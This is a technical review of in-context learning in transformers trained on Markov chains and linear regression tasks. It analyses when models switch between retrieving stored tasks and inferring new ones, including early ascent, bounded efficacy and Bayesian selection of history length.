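On new chains, the error of a transformer trained on Markov chains rises and then falls as the context grows. This pattern, called early ascent, suggests that the transformer changes strategy. Park and colleagues measured the pattern directly, but their evidence about which strategy produces each part is less direct, because they identified strategies mainly at a single context length, 400 symbols.

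### Detecting bigram use by shuffling

To find out whether a model uses symbol pairs, Park and colleagues shuffled the context and measured how much the model's error increased. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every symbol but destroys the information about which symbol follows which. A strategy that only counts single symbols should therefore do about as well as before. Their score is

bigram use = [KL(T̂ after shuffling ‖ T) − KL(T̂ before shuffling ‖ T)] / KL(S ‖ T)

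where T is the true transition matrix, T̂ contains the model's predictions, and every row of S is the chain's stationary distribution. They set negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, and averaged over training chains.

With plenty of data, bigram inference scores about 1. Its error is close to zero before shuffling, and after shuffling it predicts the stationary distribution regardless of the current symbol, so the numerator and denominator are nearly equal. Bigram retrieval also scores high, because the shuffled pairs lead it to the wrong stored chain. The test can therefore show that the network uses pairs, but not how it uses them.

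The score also depends on context length, even if the strategy doesn't change. After 20 symbols from a ten-state chain, the current symbol has appeared only about twice. The ten extra counts in the bigram formula outweigh these two observations, so bigram inference makes nearly uniform predictions with or without shuffling. By a rough calculation, pure bigram inference would score about 0.3 at 20 symbols and close to 1 at 400. Someone running this test at increasing lengths could easily mistake that rise for a switch from unigrams to bigrams.

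### Detecting retrieval with a second set of chains

To test for retrieval, Park and colleagues drew a second set of random chains, equal in number to the training set. They then gave the model a sequence from a new chain that was in neither set, and looked for the matrix in each set that was closest to the model's predictions:

retrieval proximity = 1 − [min KL(training matrix ‖ T̂) / min KL(random matrix ‖ T̂)]

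They also limited this score to between 0 and 1. If the training chains have no influence on the predictions, the two minimum distances should be about equal and the score close to 0. If the model reproduces a training matrix exactly, the score is 1.

The test needs a new chain. On a training chain, accurate bigram inference would also produce something close to a training matrix, simply because that matrix is the right answer. (The paper's main text specifies a new chain, but its appendix describes the average as one over training sequences, which would make the score much harder to interpret.)

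This test is also weak at short context lengths, because a network that is retrieving can score low. Until it settles on one stored chain, it predicts from an average of many, which is nearly uniform and doesn't resemble any particular training chain. Both tests are therefore least informative at the lengths where a change over context would begin.

The two scores work well at 400 symbols, where together they divided the trained models into four groups, one for each strategy. Park and colleagues confirmed the grouping by measuring the KL divergence between each model's predictions and those of all four strategies. The resulting phase diagram has the number of training steps and the number of training chains on its axes, and shows which strategy best matches the model at each combination.

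### Fitting a weighted sum

The two scores say little about models that combine strategies. For these, Park and colleagues relied on the weighted average of the four strategies mentioned earlier, which they call linear interpolation of algorithms:

prediction ≈ w₁ · (unigram retrieval) + w₂ · (bigram retrieval) + w₃ · (unigram inference) + w₄ · (bigram inference)

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Park and colleagues chose them to minimize the average squared difference between the two sets of probabilities, using 300 chains for each fit. The remaining error was around 0.001, rising to about 0.005 at the boundaries between strategies. If these figures are sums over the ten states, the typical error per state is about one percentage point, or two at the boundaries, compared with an average probability of 10%.

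Even when the fit is good, the individual weights may not mean much, because the method can only separate strategies that make different predictions. For example, if a network has stored four chains and is given 400 symbols from one of them, unigram retrieval and bigram retrieval will usually both identify the right chain. They then make the same predictions, so any split of the weight between them fits equally well.

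The weights may also depend on the sequence. Park and colleagues fitted them on training chains, then used them to predict the model's error on new chains. The predictions reproduced how generalization rises and falls during training, but the predicted error was always slightly higher than the real one. They suggest that the network may contain a circuit that triggers bigram retrieval more readily on sequences from training chains. This would be consistent with the calculation in the previous section, where a predictor relies less on stored tasks when they fit the context poorly. The mismatch is weak evidence, however, because it is small and could have other causes.

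Separate weights at each context length would help track how the strategy changes with context. Park and colleagues report how the weights vary with training and with the number of chains, but not with context length. They infer from a model's error and the phase diagram that it combines bigram retrieval and unigram inference in proportions that depend on context length.

### Error at different context lengths

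Additional error maps plot error against context length and training steps for models trained on 16 and on 64 chains. On training chains, error always fell with more context and more training, with no sign of a switch. It dropped sharply in the 64-chain model at around step 600, when the induction head formed, and fell more gradually in the 16-chain model.

On new chains, the 64-chain model's error dropped at the same point in training but later rose again as the model lost its ability to generalize. The 16-chain model's error rose and fell both during training and as the context grew.

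Park and colleagues plotted error against context length for individual models from different regions of the phase diagram, alongside the errors of the four strategies. In each region, the model's error followed that of the dominant strategy on both seen and new chains, especially closely for bigram inference. Two predictors can have the same error and still make different predictions, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of outputs. But it suggests that a model well inside one region follows much the same strategy at short and long context lengths. If so, most models don't switch strategies as the context grows, and the ones that do should lie near a boundary between regions.

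### Early ascent

Park and colleagues found early ascent in models trained on 16 and on 32 chains, once the models had trained long enough for bigram retrieval to dominate at short context lengths. They attribute the rise in error to retrieval settling on one stored chain. By a rough calculation for 16 stored chains, a single wrong chain would typically have most of the weight within about 20 symbols.

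They explain the fall by a shift to unigram inference at longer lengths. We can check whether this is plausible by estimating, from how the chains are drawn, the error each strategy should have on a new ten-state chain. The values below are these estimates, not measurements of a trained network.

| Prediction rule | Approximate error on a new chain |
|---|---|
| Average of 16 stored chains, before reading any context | 0.55 |
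| Closest of 16 stored chains, after a long context | 0.7 |
| Unigram inference, after a long context | 0.5 |
| Bigram inference, after 400 symbols | 0.1 |

A network that used only bigram retrieval would start at about 0.55 and end at about 0.7. It could rise above 0.7 before settling there, because the stored chain that best fits the first 20 symbols is often not the one that best fits the next 200. A small fall after the rise could therefore happen without a change of strategy. A return to the starting level is much harder to explain by retrieval alone, since one of 16 random chains is very unlikely to be that close to a new chain. Park and colleagues say that the model recovers the lost performance, which suggests a second strategy.

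It should also be possible to identify that strategy from the level at which the error settles. With unigram inference, the error should level off at about 0.5, so even after hundreds of symbols the network would predict the new chain only slightly better than it did before reading anything. With bigram inference, the error would fall to around 0.1 by 400 symbols. This recovery would be similar to the one in the previous section's coin example, where the predictor recovered almost completely because it could estimate the new coin's bias.

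### Why unigram inference?

In the calculations by Gibson and colleagues, unigram inference is the least accurate of the four strategies at every context length. On accuracy alone, a network that could do both unigram and bigram inference should use bigram inference.

Park and colleagues base their explanation on the phase diagram, in which networks trained on few chains start with unigram inference and then move to retrieval, without a period in which bigram inference dominates. Unigram inference is therefore the only kind of inference such a network is known to have learned. In support of this, Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains generally went straight from unigram inference to retrieval and did not develop an induction head.

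Unigram inference would also predict a new chain better than a wrong stored chain does. On a new chain, the closest of 16 stored chains loses roughly 0.6 nats per symbol compared with the true chain, while unigram inference loses roughly 0.3 once it has a reasonable estimate of the frequencies. Each symbol then adds about 0.3 nats of evidence for unigram inference, so a network that weights its strategies by past performance would eventually switch to it.

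The case for unigram inference is stronger with 16 chains than with 32. Park and colleagues saw bigram inference emerge temporarily during training in models with roughly 32 to 1,024 chains, which puts 32 at the edge of the range. They also raise the possibility that bigram inference develops in networks with fewer than 64 chains but stays hidden because retrieval dominates the output. They propose disabling bigram retrieval to see whether bigram inference appears, but they don't yet know how to do this. Until this is tested, unigram inference is the most likely explanation for the recovery, mainly because bigram inference seems to be absent.

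### Bounded efficacy

Lin and Lee use the term "bounded efficacy" for a pattern in which wrongly labelled examples help a model at first, but stop helping or do harm as their number grows. A Markov chain has no labels, so Park and colleagues shuffled the context instead. Shuffling breaks the link between each symbol and its successor, much as wrong labels break the link between a question and its answer. As the shuffled context grew longer, the model's error first fell, then stopped falling and rose slightly.

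The paper attributes the initial improvement to unigram retrieval, which identifies a stored chain by its symbol frequencies. Shuffling doesn't change those frequencies, so the model can still find the right chain and use its real transition probabilities. With more context, the model relies mainly on bigram inference, which estimates the transitions from the shuffled sequence and so gets them wrong.

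In the two-state chain from the first section, 5/6 of the symbols are As, but an A follows a B only half the time. Shuffling a long sequence from this chain makes the order random, so an A then follows a B about 83% of the time. If the network has stored this chain, unigram retrieval still gives A the chain's correct probability of 50% after a B, while bigram inference gives it about 83%.

A long shuffled sequence looks like the output of a different Markov chain, one whose rows all equal the stationary distribution. Bigram inference estimates that chain correctly, and its predictions count as errors only because Park and colleagues compare them with the original chain. Bounded efficacy could therefore come from the same kind of switch as early ascent. In both cases the stored chains explain the sequence badly, and evidence for inference builds up as the context grows. The switch reduces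 the measured error in early ascent because the new chain is the correct answer, but increases it here because the correct answer is still the original chain.

The explanation of the initial improvement is hard to apply to new chains, yet Park and colleagues describe the plotted error as error on new chains. A new chain has no correct match among the stored ones. Unigram retrieval could find stored chains with similar symbol frequencies, but their transitions would have little else in common with the new chain. If it averaged many such chains, it would come close to predicting the stationary distribution, which by the same rough calculations as before would reduce the error only from about 0.55 to about 0.5. The explanation works much better for a shuffled sequence from a training chain, where unigram retrieval can recover the actual transition matrix.

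Early ascent needs bigram retrieval and unigram inference, while bounded efficacy needs unigram retrieval and bigram inference, so we expect to find the two effects in different networks or at different stages of training. Unigram retrieval and bigram inference are most likely to occur together in networks that rely on unigram retrieval for a long time before bigram inference appears. Park and colleagues found this order in a network that was trained on 128 chains and used a different method of encoding symbol positions.

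### How sharp is the change?

According to Park and colleagues, changes in context length and in training can both cause transitions between strategies, some of them sharp. The clearest sharp transition occurs during training, when the induction head forms at around step 600. Other transitions during training are slow. In the 64-chain model, for example, bigram retrieval began to replace bigram inference after about 1,000 steps and took over gradually. Park and colleagues don't give a comparable measure of how quickly a model changes strategy as its context grows.

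If the network weighs its strategies in a Bayesian way, we can estimate how quickly the switch should happen. With 16 stored chains and unigram inference gaining 0.3 nats per symbol, its weight would rise from 10% to 90%, a change of 4.4 nats in log-odds, in about 15 symbols. But chance differences between sequences would shift the switching point by several dozen symbols in either direction. The published errors are averages over 30 repetitions of ten sequences each, so even fairly abrupt switches in individual sequences would produce a gradual curve. To measure how abrupt the switch is, we would need to compare the model's predictions with those of each strategy at every position in individual sequences.

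### Later studies of context length

Later work on this task has mostly studied the effects of training and data. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, a workshop paper on the same kind of Markov-chain mixture, presents a phase diagram of these effects. Gibson and colleagues reproduced the four strategies over a wide range of conditions but did not separate short contexts from long ones.

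In their calculations for 128 training chains, however, the losses of unigram retrieval and bigram inference cross as the sequence grows. Gibson and colleagues associate short sequences with identifying the task and long ones with estimating its statistics, the same order that Park and colleagues propose for bounded efficacy. Judging by the numbers given earlier for these two strategies, the order on training chains should be the opposite. At 1,000 symbols, unigram retrieval is close to its best and bigram inference is not, so retrieval should have the lower loss there, and bigram inference could only have had the lower loss on shorter sequences. If a real network nevertheless moves from unigram retrieval to bigram inference, the reason must be something other than their accuracy on ordinary training sequences. For example, the sequence may be new or shuffled, so that the stored chains explain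 it badly.

Wurgaft and colleagues studied a simpler version of the task, in which each sequence consists of independent draws from one of many urns, each with a different mixture of balls. The order of the draws carries no information, so a switch between unigrams and bigrams cannot occur. They expect their formula to extend easily to all four Markov-chain strategies, but they leave this and predicting the model's behaviour on new tasks to future work.

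*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) varies the context length given to trained transformers. One experiment averages over 15 sequences from each of 250 transition matrices. The paper compares chains in which the next symbol depends on different numbers of previous symbols, so it tests how many previous symbols a model uses as the context grows, not whether the model switches from retrieval to inference.

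## How does a model decide how many previous symbols to use?

In the Markov chains discussed so far, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. In an order-k Markov chain, they depend on the last k symbols, which we call the history. A model that is given chains of several orders has to infer from the context how long a history to use, and the best length can change as the context grows.

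A model's choice of how many previous symbols to use is separate from its choice between retrieval and inference. When Yan and colleagues repeated their experiments with longer histories, models still moved from retrieval to inference as task diversity rose. With a two-symbol alphabet, this happened at every order they tested, up to 10. The models below trained on thousands of chains or on a new chain for every sequence, so the only question is how they infer.

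### What a longer history costs

The best rule with a longer history always fits a given sequence at least as well as the best rule with a shorter one. An order-3 rule can match any order-1 rule by giving the same probabilities after all histories that end in the same symbol. It can also fit differences between those histories, including differences due to chance.

Using more previous symbols requires estimating more probabilities. With V symbols there are Vᵏ possible histories of length k, each with V − 1 free probabilities, so an order-k chain has Vᵏ(V − 1) free parameters. For three symbols, that is 6 at order 1, 18 at order 2 and 54 at order 3. For ten symbols, it is 90, 900 and 9,000.

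Ekbote, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) proved in *What One Cannot, Two Can* that two layers are enough for a transformer to represent the statistics of a Markov chain of any order. The architecture therefore does not force a transformer to use short histories, though a network may still fail to learn these statistics.

### Weighing fit against the penalty

Bayes' rule compares orders by how probable each one makes the whole context, averaged over all the chains of that order. As in the earlier log-odds formula, estimating each free parameter costs about half the logarithm of the number of observations. For a long context of T symbols, this gives

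log p(context | order k) ≈ best fit of order k − [Vᵏ(V − 1)/2] log T

The best fit is the log probability of the context under whichever order-k chain fits it best. Comparing order k with order 1 gives

log odds for order k ≈ cT − [(Vᵏ − V)(V − 1)/2] log T

where c is the average log probability gained per symbol by using the longer history. If the extra symbols carry no information, c is zero and the penalty decides. If they carry any, the first term eventually wins, because T grows faster than log T. Statisticians call this penalized score the Bayesian Information Criterion. Csiszár and Shields (2000), in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator*, proved that it picks the true order once the sequence is long enough, even with no upper limit on the orders considered.

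Suppose each symbol in a sequence of As and Bs repeats the one two places back with probability 0.6, regardless of the symbol between them. Bigram statistics don't help predict the next symbol, because A and B are equally likely after either symbol. An order-2 rule lowers the average loss by about 0.020 nats per symbol. It has four parameters to the bigram rule's two, which adds log T to the penalty, so the formula predicts that order 2 becomes the better choice at about 280 symbols.

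We can also calculate the weights exactly. If A has followed a history a times and B has followed it b times, those symbols have probability a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, as for the unknown coin earlier. Multiplying these probabilities over all histories gives the probability of the context under each order. The table assumes that the orders have equal prior weights and that the counts match the expected proportions exactly.

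| Symbols read | Weight on order 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.39 |
| 120 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0.63 |
| 240 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 0.99 |

The predictor first gives more weight to the shorter history and switches to the longer one at 120 symbols, less than half the length the formula gives. The formula overestimates this length mostly because the penalty for estimating a history's probabilities depends on how often that history has occurred, and each of the four histories has occurred only about T/4 times.

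Exact Bayesian selection adds no penalty for histories that have never occurred. Csiszár and Shields also proved that, if the order can be arbitrarily high, this method can choose too high an order for completely random sequences. A very long history is almost always new, so a model that uses such histories gives every symbol equal probability, which is exactly right for a completely random sequence.

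Evidence also builds up more slowly against an unnecessarily long history than for a necessary one. If the As and Bs were fair coin flips, order 2 would still have 3% of the weight after 400 symbols, because the evidence against its two unnecessary parameters grows only logarithmically. With an alphabet of three symbols and a choice between orders 1 and 3, order 3 has 48 unnecessary parameters, so its weight falls much faster.

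### Transformers trained on two orders

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues) tested whether transformers make this trade-off. Each training sequence came from a new random Markov chain over three symbols, with order 1 and order 3 equally likely. After training on sequences of 300 symbols, a six-layer transformer matched bigram statistics most closely on new order-1 chains. On new order-3 chains, it most closely matched tetragram statistics, which record what followed each three-symbol history. A second network, trained on chains of orders 1 and 2, likewise matched bigram statistics on order-1 chains and trigram statistics on order-2 chains.

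A network trained only on order-3 chains kept using tetragram statistics for order-1 sequences. The preference for the shorter history therefore depends on the training mixture and isn't built into the architecture.

They also varied the share of order-1 sequences in training from 10% to 90%. The network learned the bigram rule even when the share was small, but a large share made the tetragram rule hard to learn, and the network tended to make bigram-like predictions instead. Bayesian weighting can't explain this, because a 90% share shifts the log odds by only log 9, or 2.2 nats, which a few dozen symbols from a typical order-3 chain would outweigh. Larger training batches reduced the problem, which suggests that these networks were trained on too few order-3 sequences to learn the tetragram rule.

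### The effect of context length

To test the effect of context length, Deora and colleagues trained a network on 400-symbol sequences from Markov chains of orders 1 and 3, then gave it shorter and longer prompts. On order-1 sequences, the network's divergence from bigram statistics stayed low and nearly constant. Its divergence from tetragram statistics was large for short contexts and shrank as the context grew, because bigram and tetragram frequencies approach the same probabilities on an order-1 chain.

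Deora and colleagues take the large gap at short lengths as further evidence that the network prefers the simpler explanation. The close match to bigrams supports this, but the gap is weak evidence because they compare the network with raw frequencies. If a three-symbol history has occurred twice and the same symbol followed both times, the raw tetragram frequencies give that symbol a probability of 100%, while an order-3 rule that adds 1 to each count gives it 60%. So even a network that always used order 3 would be far from the raw frequencies when the context is short.

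At lengths of 200 or more, the network's predictions on order-3 sequences matched tetragram statistics best. The same was true on order-4 sequences, which it had never seen in training, and it showed no sign of using a fourth previous symbol. On order-2 sequences, also new to it, its predictions did not follow bigram statistics, but they did not clearly favor trigram or tetragram statistics either. At 300 symbols, the relative gap between its best and second-best match was only 0.11, compared with 1.6 on order-1 sequences and 1.1 on order-3 sequences. Some ambiguity is unavoidable because trigram and tetragram frequencies approach the same probabilities on an order-2 chain.

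The network was already using tetragrams 200 symbols into an order-3 sequence, though the penalty formula suggests that it should begin with bigrams and switch much later. By a rough calculation, the longer history gains about 0.23 nats per symbol on these chains, and order 3 would overtake order 1 at nearly 700 symbols. The formula is a poor guide here because its approximation assumes plenty of data, and at 200 symbols each of the 27 histories has occurred only about seven times.

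The exact calculation, however, shows that the log odds for the true order are never negative on average, at any length, when the chains come from the same distribution as in training. An ideal predictor would start by weighting the orders equally and steadily shift weight to the right one, typically giving it more than nine-tenths by about 100 symbols. An early preference for the shorter history, as in the table above, should appear mainly on chains where the older symbols have unusually little effect. Comparisons that start at 200 symbols miss most of the change.

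Deora and colleagues found a similar preference in linear regression with 10 or 20 input variables, where half of the training tasks used only the first half of the variables. When there were enough examples to determine the coefficients for the first half of the variables but not for all of them, least squares fit the examples perfectly with either set. The transformer's predictions were closer to those of least squares using only the first half.

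They also gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted two rules: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three particular bits. When the rules gave different labels for a new string, GPT-4 mostly copied the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers matched that rule more often. This is consistent with a penalty for complexity, but the number of possible rules of each kind explains little of the result. With five bits, there are ten possible majority-of-three rules and five possible copying rules, only twice as many. Copying may simply be more familiar to GPT-4.

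### Blending histories of different lengths

Earlier language models, which counted short runs of words, faced the same shortage of data. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing uses fixed weights to average the predictions from histories of every length. Katz back-off uses the longest history that has occurred before and ignores the rest.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that an induction-head circuit can do something in between. It looks for earlier places that match the last k symbols, but also gives some weight to places that match only part of them. The weight on matches of i symbols is

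λᵢ = γⁱKᵢ / Σⱼ γʲKⱼ

Here Kᵢ is the number of such matches in the context, summed over every choice of i positions, and γ increases with the strength of the attention weights. A place that matches the full history also counts as a partial match. If the full history has never occurred, its count is zero and the circuit uses only partial matches. As γ becomes very large, the circuit relies on the fullest matches available, much like Katz back-off.

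The weights therefore depend on how often this history has occurred compared with its parts. They depend much less on context length, because doubling the context roughly doubles every Kᵢ and leaves their ratios about the same. To rely more on full matches as data accumulate, the network must also increase γ. D'Angelo and colleagues derive a setting of γ that imitates adding 1 to each count. For order-2 chains over five symbols, it puts about 27% of the weight on full matches at 50 symbols and 80% at 500. Their hand-built network uses a different γ at each length. They scored only the last prediction in each training sequence, so a network trained at a single length needs only one value of γ.

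The circuit can also do this with a special symbol at the start of every sequence. Giving that symbol a fixed amount of attention has the same effect as adding a constant to every count. As the context grows, real matches outweigh the constant, with no change in γ.

The method the trained networks used depended on the data. In one training distribution, D'Angelo and colleagues drew the probabilities for every two-symbol history independently, so a shorter history gave no extra information. Networks with a start symbol attended only to exact matches and to that symbol. In the other distribution, histories ending in the same symbol had similar probabilities, and networks blended full and partial matches even when they had a start symbol. They gave more weight to a match on the most recent symbol than to a match on the older one, which makes sense because only the most recent symbol linked the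 histories. Blending helps here because a shorter history provides a reasonable estimate when the full one is rare. It does not reflect uncertainty about the order, since every chain had order 2.

### Chains whose order varies

In a variable-order Markov chain, the number of previous symbols that matter depends on what those symbols are. With the symbols a, b and c, for instance, the last symbol might be enough to predict the next one if it is b or c, but if it is a, the symbol before it matters too. Such a chain has five relevant histories (b, c, aa, ba and ca) and ten free parameters, compared with 18 for a full order-2 chain. We can draw the histories as a tree in which each split adds one earlier symbol.

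A predictor has to infer both the tree and the probabilities. With three symbols and histories of up to five symbols, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ possible trees. Context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, averages over all of them without listing them. For each history s, it calculates Pₑ(s), the probability of all the symbols that followed s if looking further back makes no difference. It then works from the longest histories to the shortest. For two symbols, the rule is

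P(s) = λPₑ(s) + (1 − λ) P(As) P(Bs)

where As and Bs are the history s with one older symbol added, and λ is the prior probability that the tree stops at s. At the maximum length, P(s) is just Pₑ(s). The value at the top of the tree, where the history is empty, is the probability of the whole context. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) contains a proof that this equals the exact Bayesian average over all trees.

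The earlier context ABABABA gives an example, with a maximum history of one symbol and λ = 1/2. Three Bs and three As follow the first A. If the previous symbol doesn't matter, this sequence of six symbols has probability 3! 3!/7!, or 1/140. If it does, the three Bs that followed As have probability 1/4, and so do the three As that followed Bs, so the sequence has probability 1/16. The odds are therefore 8.75 to 1 in favour of using the previous symbol. The probability that the next symbol is B is 0.8 if the previous symbol matters and 0.5 if it doesn't, and the average weighted by these odds is 0.77.

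Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning*, showed that the algorithm's next prediction is always a weighted average over history lengths, from zero to the maximum. The weights depend on the current history and the amount of data, so the length with the largest weight can change from one symbol to the next.

Transformers were trained on random trees over three symbols, with histories of up to five symbols and contexts of 1,536 symbols. A one-layer network did only slightly better than unigram statistics. Networks with two or more layers had a loss fairly close to that of context-tree weighting throughout the context, and the improvement from extra layers levelled off at about four. A standard smoothing method based on a single maximum order did much worse than context-tree weighting.

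Networks without feedforward layers also did badly. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention providing frequencies but not counts. A symbol that followed a history two times out of three has the same frequency as one that followed it 200 times out of 300, but the second estimate deserves much more weight. In a partly hand-built network, removing the information about counts made predictions worse, and supplying the counts directly brought performance close to that of an ordinary two-layer transformer.

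### When a blend becomes a choice

A network with nearly the same loss as context-tree weighting also makes similar predictions. Feder and Urbanke (2026) note in *Learning Source Structure* that, for sequences drawn from the training distribution, a network's extra loss over the ideal Bayesian predictor equals the average KL divergence between the two predictors' outputs. A network that approaches the ideal loss must therefore also approach the ideal blend of history lengths.

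Feder and Urbanke tested blending more directly by training networks on three families of 64-symbol sources without telling them which family produced each sequence. After four symbols, their four-layer networks were within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of the Bayesian average over families in two runs, compared with almost 0.02 bits for two-layer networks. The families differ in structure and not only in order, but the result shows that a transformer can blend explanations when it has little evidence.

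As in the coin example, a Bayesian blend of orders can look like a choice of one order. When the training mixture contains orders 1 and 3, this happens within about 100 symbols, because order 3's 48 extra parameters soon make the evidence decisive. The blend remains visible for longer when the orders differ by only a few parameters, or when the older symbols have a weak effect. In variable-order chains, the weights for common histories can settle quickly while the weights for rare histories in the same context remain uncertain.

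The penalty disappears if every candidate has the same number of parameters. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) trained transformers on chains that shared one transition matrix but differed in how far back the relevant symbol was (the lag). The ideal predictor averages over the possible lags at first, then puts nearly all its weight on the one that fits best. Their hand-built three-layer transformer performed as well as trained ones, but it weights each lag by its average fit per symbol, whereas Bayes' rule uses the total fit. With fixed attention weights, the weight it gives the best-fitting lag levels off as the context grows, while the weight under Bayes' rule keeps increasing.

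## What happens when the tasks are linear regressions?

In linear regression, a task is a single list of coefficients, and a model can adjust a stored task slightly to fit new examples. The Markov-chain experiments leave open whether a model abandons its stored tasks and estimates a new task from scratch, or gradually adjusts a stored task until it fits.

Each sequence has a hidden coefficient vector w. The model reads pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each label y is w · x plus random noise. It then reads one more input, the query, and predicts its label. Context length here is the number of pairs before the query.

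### Two reference predictors

In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, w and each input had eight components drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the noise had variance σ² = 0.25. Each training sequence used one w from a finite list. Training minimized squared error, so the ideal prediction is the average label under the posterior.

If the prior contains only the stored vectors w⁽¹⁾, w⁽²⁾ and so on, this gives the memorizing predictor:

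ŵ = Σᵢ aᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with aᵢ ∝ exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²]

The weights aᵢ sum to 1, and a stored vector loses weight when it predicts the labels badly. If the prior is the whole normal distribution, the result is ridge regression, the generalizing predictor:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X has one row per example, y lists the labels, and I is the identity matrix. With no examples, ridge regression predicts zero, while the memorizing predictor uses the plain average of the stored vectors.

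Raventós and colleagues compared a transformer with each predictor by averaging the squared difference between their predictions over all 16 positions in the sequence. The shift towards ridge regression with more training tasks, described earlier, therefore doesn't show how the transformer's closeness to each predictor changes with the number of examples.

We can still calculate where the two predictors differ. Suppose there are 64 stored tasks and we measure error without label noise. Identifying one task in 64 takes log 64, or 4.2 nats, and each example from a stored task provides roughly 1.7 nats, so the memorizing predictor is nearly exact after about three examples. Ridge regression's squared error starts at 8, is still about 5 after three examples, and falls to about 0.3 after 15. The predictors nearly agree at the start and at the end, so a test for retrieval on seen tasks should measure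 errors over the first few examples.

On a new task, the memorizing predictor's error rises before it falls. By a rough calculation, it goes from about 8 to about 10 after three examples, because the predictor settles on a stored task that fits those examples but is wrong in the directions they don't cover. With more examples, it settles on the stored task closest to the new one overall, and the error falls to between 4 and 5. Unlike in the Markov-chain task, then, an error well below its starting level indicates a second strategy only if it is also below the error of the best stored task.

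Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks between two training tasks. They moved gradually from one stored vector to another, keeping the vector's length close to that of the endpoints. With 32 training tasks, the transformer's error matched that of the memorizing predictor all along the path. With 1,024, it did better than the memorizing predictor in the middle of the path but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

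### Groups of similar tasks

Lin and Lee replace the list of separate tasks with groups of similar ones. Their theory describes an ideal Bayesian predictor for data generated as follows:

1. Choose a group m with probability πₘ. Each group has a typical input μₘ and a typical coefficient vector wₘ.
2. Draw the task's own average input μ and coefficients w from normal distributions around μₘ and wₘ, with standard deviations σ_μ and σ_w.
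3. Draw inputs around μ with standard deviation σₓ, and labels around w · x with standard deviation σ_y.

This prior is a mixture of Gaussians. After any number of examples, the posterior is also a mixture of Gaussians with the same number of groups, so we can follow exactly what the examples change.

They change the weight of each group, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting. When the groups are narrow, the log odds between groups 1 and 2 are approximately

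log(π₁/π₂) + Σ [(x − μ₂)² − (x − μ₁)²] / 2σₓ² + Σ [(y − w₂ · x)² − (y − w₁ · x)²] / 2σ_y²

The first sum compares how well the groups explain the inputs, including the query because it is also given to the model. The second compares how well they explain the labels.

The examples also move the centre of each group, which Lin and Lee call shifting. They assume that the labels in the context come from a fixed vector w* without noise. With one coefficient, the new centre of group m is

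w̃ₘ = w* + (wₘ − w*) / (1 + δ Σ x²), where δ = σ_w² / σ_y²

As examples accumulate, the denominator grows and every centre approaches w*. The predicted coefficient is the average of the shifted centres, weighted by the updated group weights.

Lin and Lee say the predictor is in retrieval mode when re-weighting has the larger effect and in learning mode when shifting does. Both processes begin with the first example, and either can come to have the larger effect while the other continues.

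### Why re-weighting comes first

At first, the evidence for one group over another grows in proportion to the number of examples, at a rate that hardly depends on how narrow the groups are. A few nats of evidence are enough to settle the weights. Shifting does depend on the groups' width, and is slower when they are narrow. A group's centre has moved halfway to w* when δ Σ x² reaches 1, which takes 500 examples if δ is 1/1,000 and x² averages 2.

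The predictor therefore chooses a group long before it adjusts that group's coefficients if the groups are narrow, but does both together if they are wide, in which case there may be no separate retrieval phase. If σ_w is zero, each group is a single stored task whose centre can't move, so the predictor always stays in the retrieval phase.

Re-weighting also slows down once every centre has moved close to w*, because all the groups then predict new labels about equally well, and the log odds approach a finite limit.

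### A case with one coefficient

Lin and Lee use a case with two equally common groups and a single coefficient. Group A has inputs around +1 and coefficients around −1, while group B has inputs around −1 and coefficients around +1. Both σ_μ and σ_w are 0.05, σₓ is 1 and σ_y is 2.

The context has inputs around +1, like those of group A, but its true coefficient is +1, as in group B. On average, each example's input adds 2 nats in favour of A, and its label adds 1 nat in favour of B. The labels provide less evidence because the predictor allows for noise in them. The query's input adds 2 nats for A, so the log odds for A after k examples are about k + 2 at first.

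The table below comes from putting average inputs into their formulas.

| Examples | Weight on group A | Centre of group A | Predicted coefficient | Squared error of coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | −1.00 | −0.76 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −1.00 | −0.90 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 0.997 | −0.99 | −0.98 | 3.94 |
| 32 | 1.00 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 3.70 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −0.78 | −0.78 | 3.16 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
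| 8,000 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The error rises for the first few examples because group A gains weight. It then falls only because the centre of group A moves towards +1. Group B had the right coefficient from the beginning, but the predictor hardly uses it even after 8,000 examples.

The average rise is smaller than the table suggests because real sequences vary. By a rough calculation, the mean squared error of the predicted label rises from 7.2 with no examples to about 7.8 after ten, then returns to 7.2 after a little over 40.

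The early ascent theorem generalizes this case. Each group's score is its squared input mismatch divided by 2σₓ² plus its mean squared label mismatch divided by 2σ_y². A narrow prior retrieves the group with the lowest score. Here group A scores 0 + 1 and group B scores 2 + 0, so the predictor retrieves A. Early ascent follows if the groups are narrow enough and the retrieved group's predictions are worse than those made with no examples.

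The last condition matters because the error falls from the start if we increase both σ_μ and σ_w from 0.05 to 0.5. The centre of group A then moves halfway to the true coefficient after eight examples instead of 800, and the predicted coefficient goes from −0.66 with no examples to −0.52 after one.

### The same curve with wrong labels

Bounded efficacy follows from the same posterior. Suppose we want group A's task, which has a coefficient of −1, but someone has wrongly labelled the examples using a coefficient of +1. The predictions in the table don't change, but we now measure their error from −1. The squared error falls from 0.06 with no examples to almost zero after four, then rises to 0.05 after 100 and 1 after 800. The inputs help the predictor find the right group, and the wrong labels later pull that group's coefficient away from −1.

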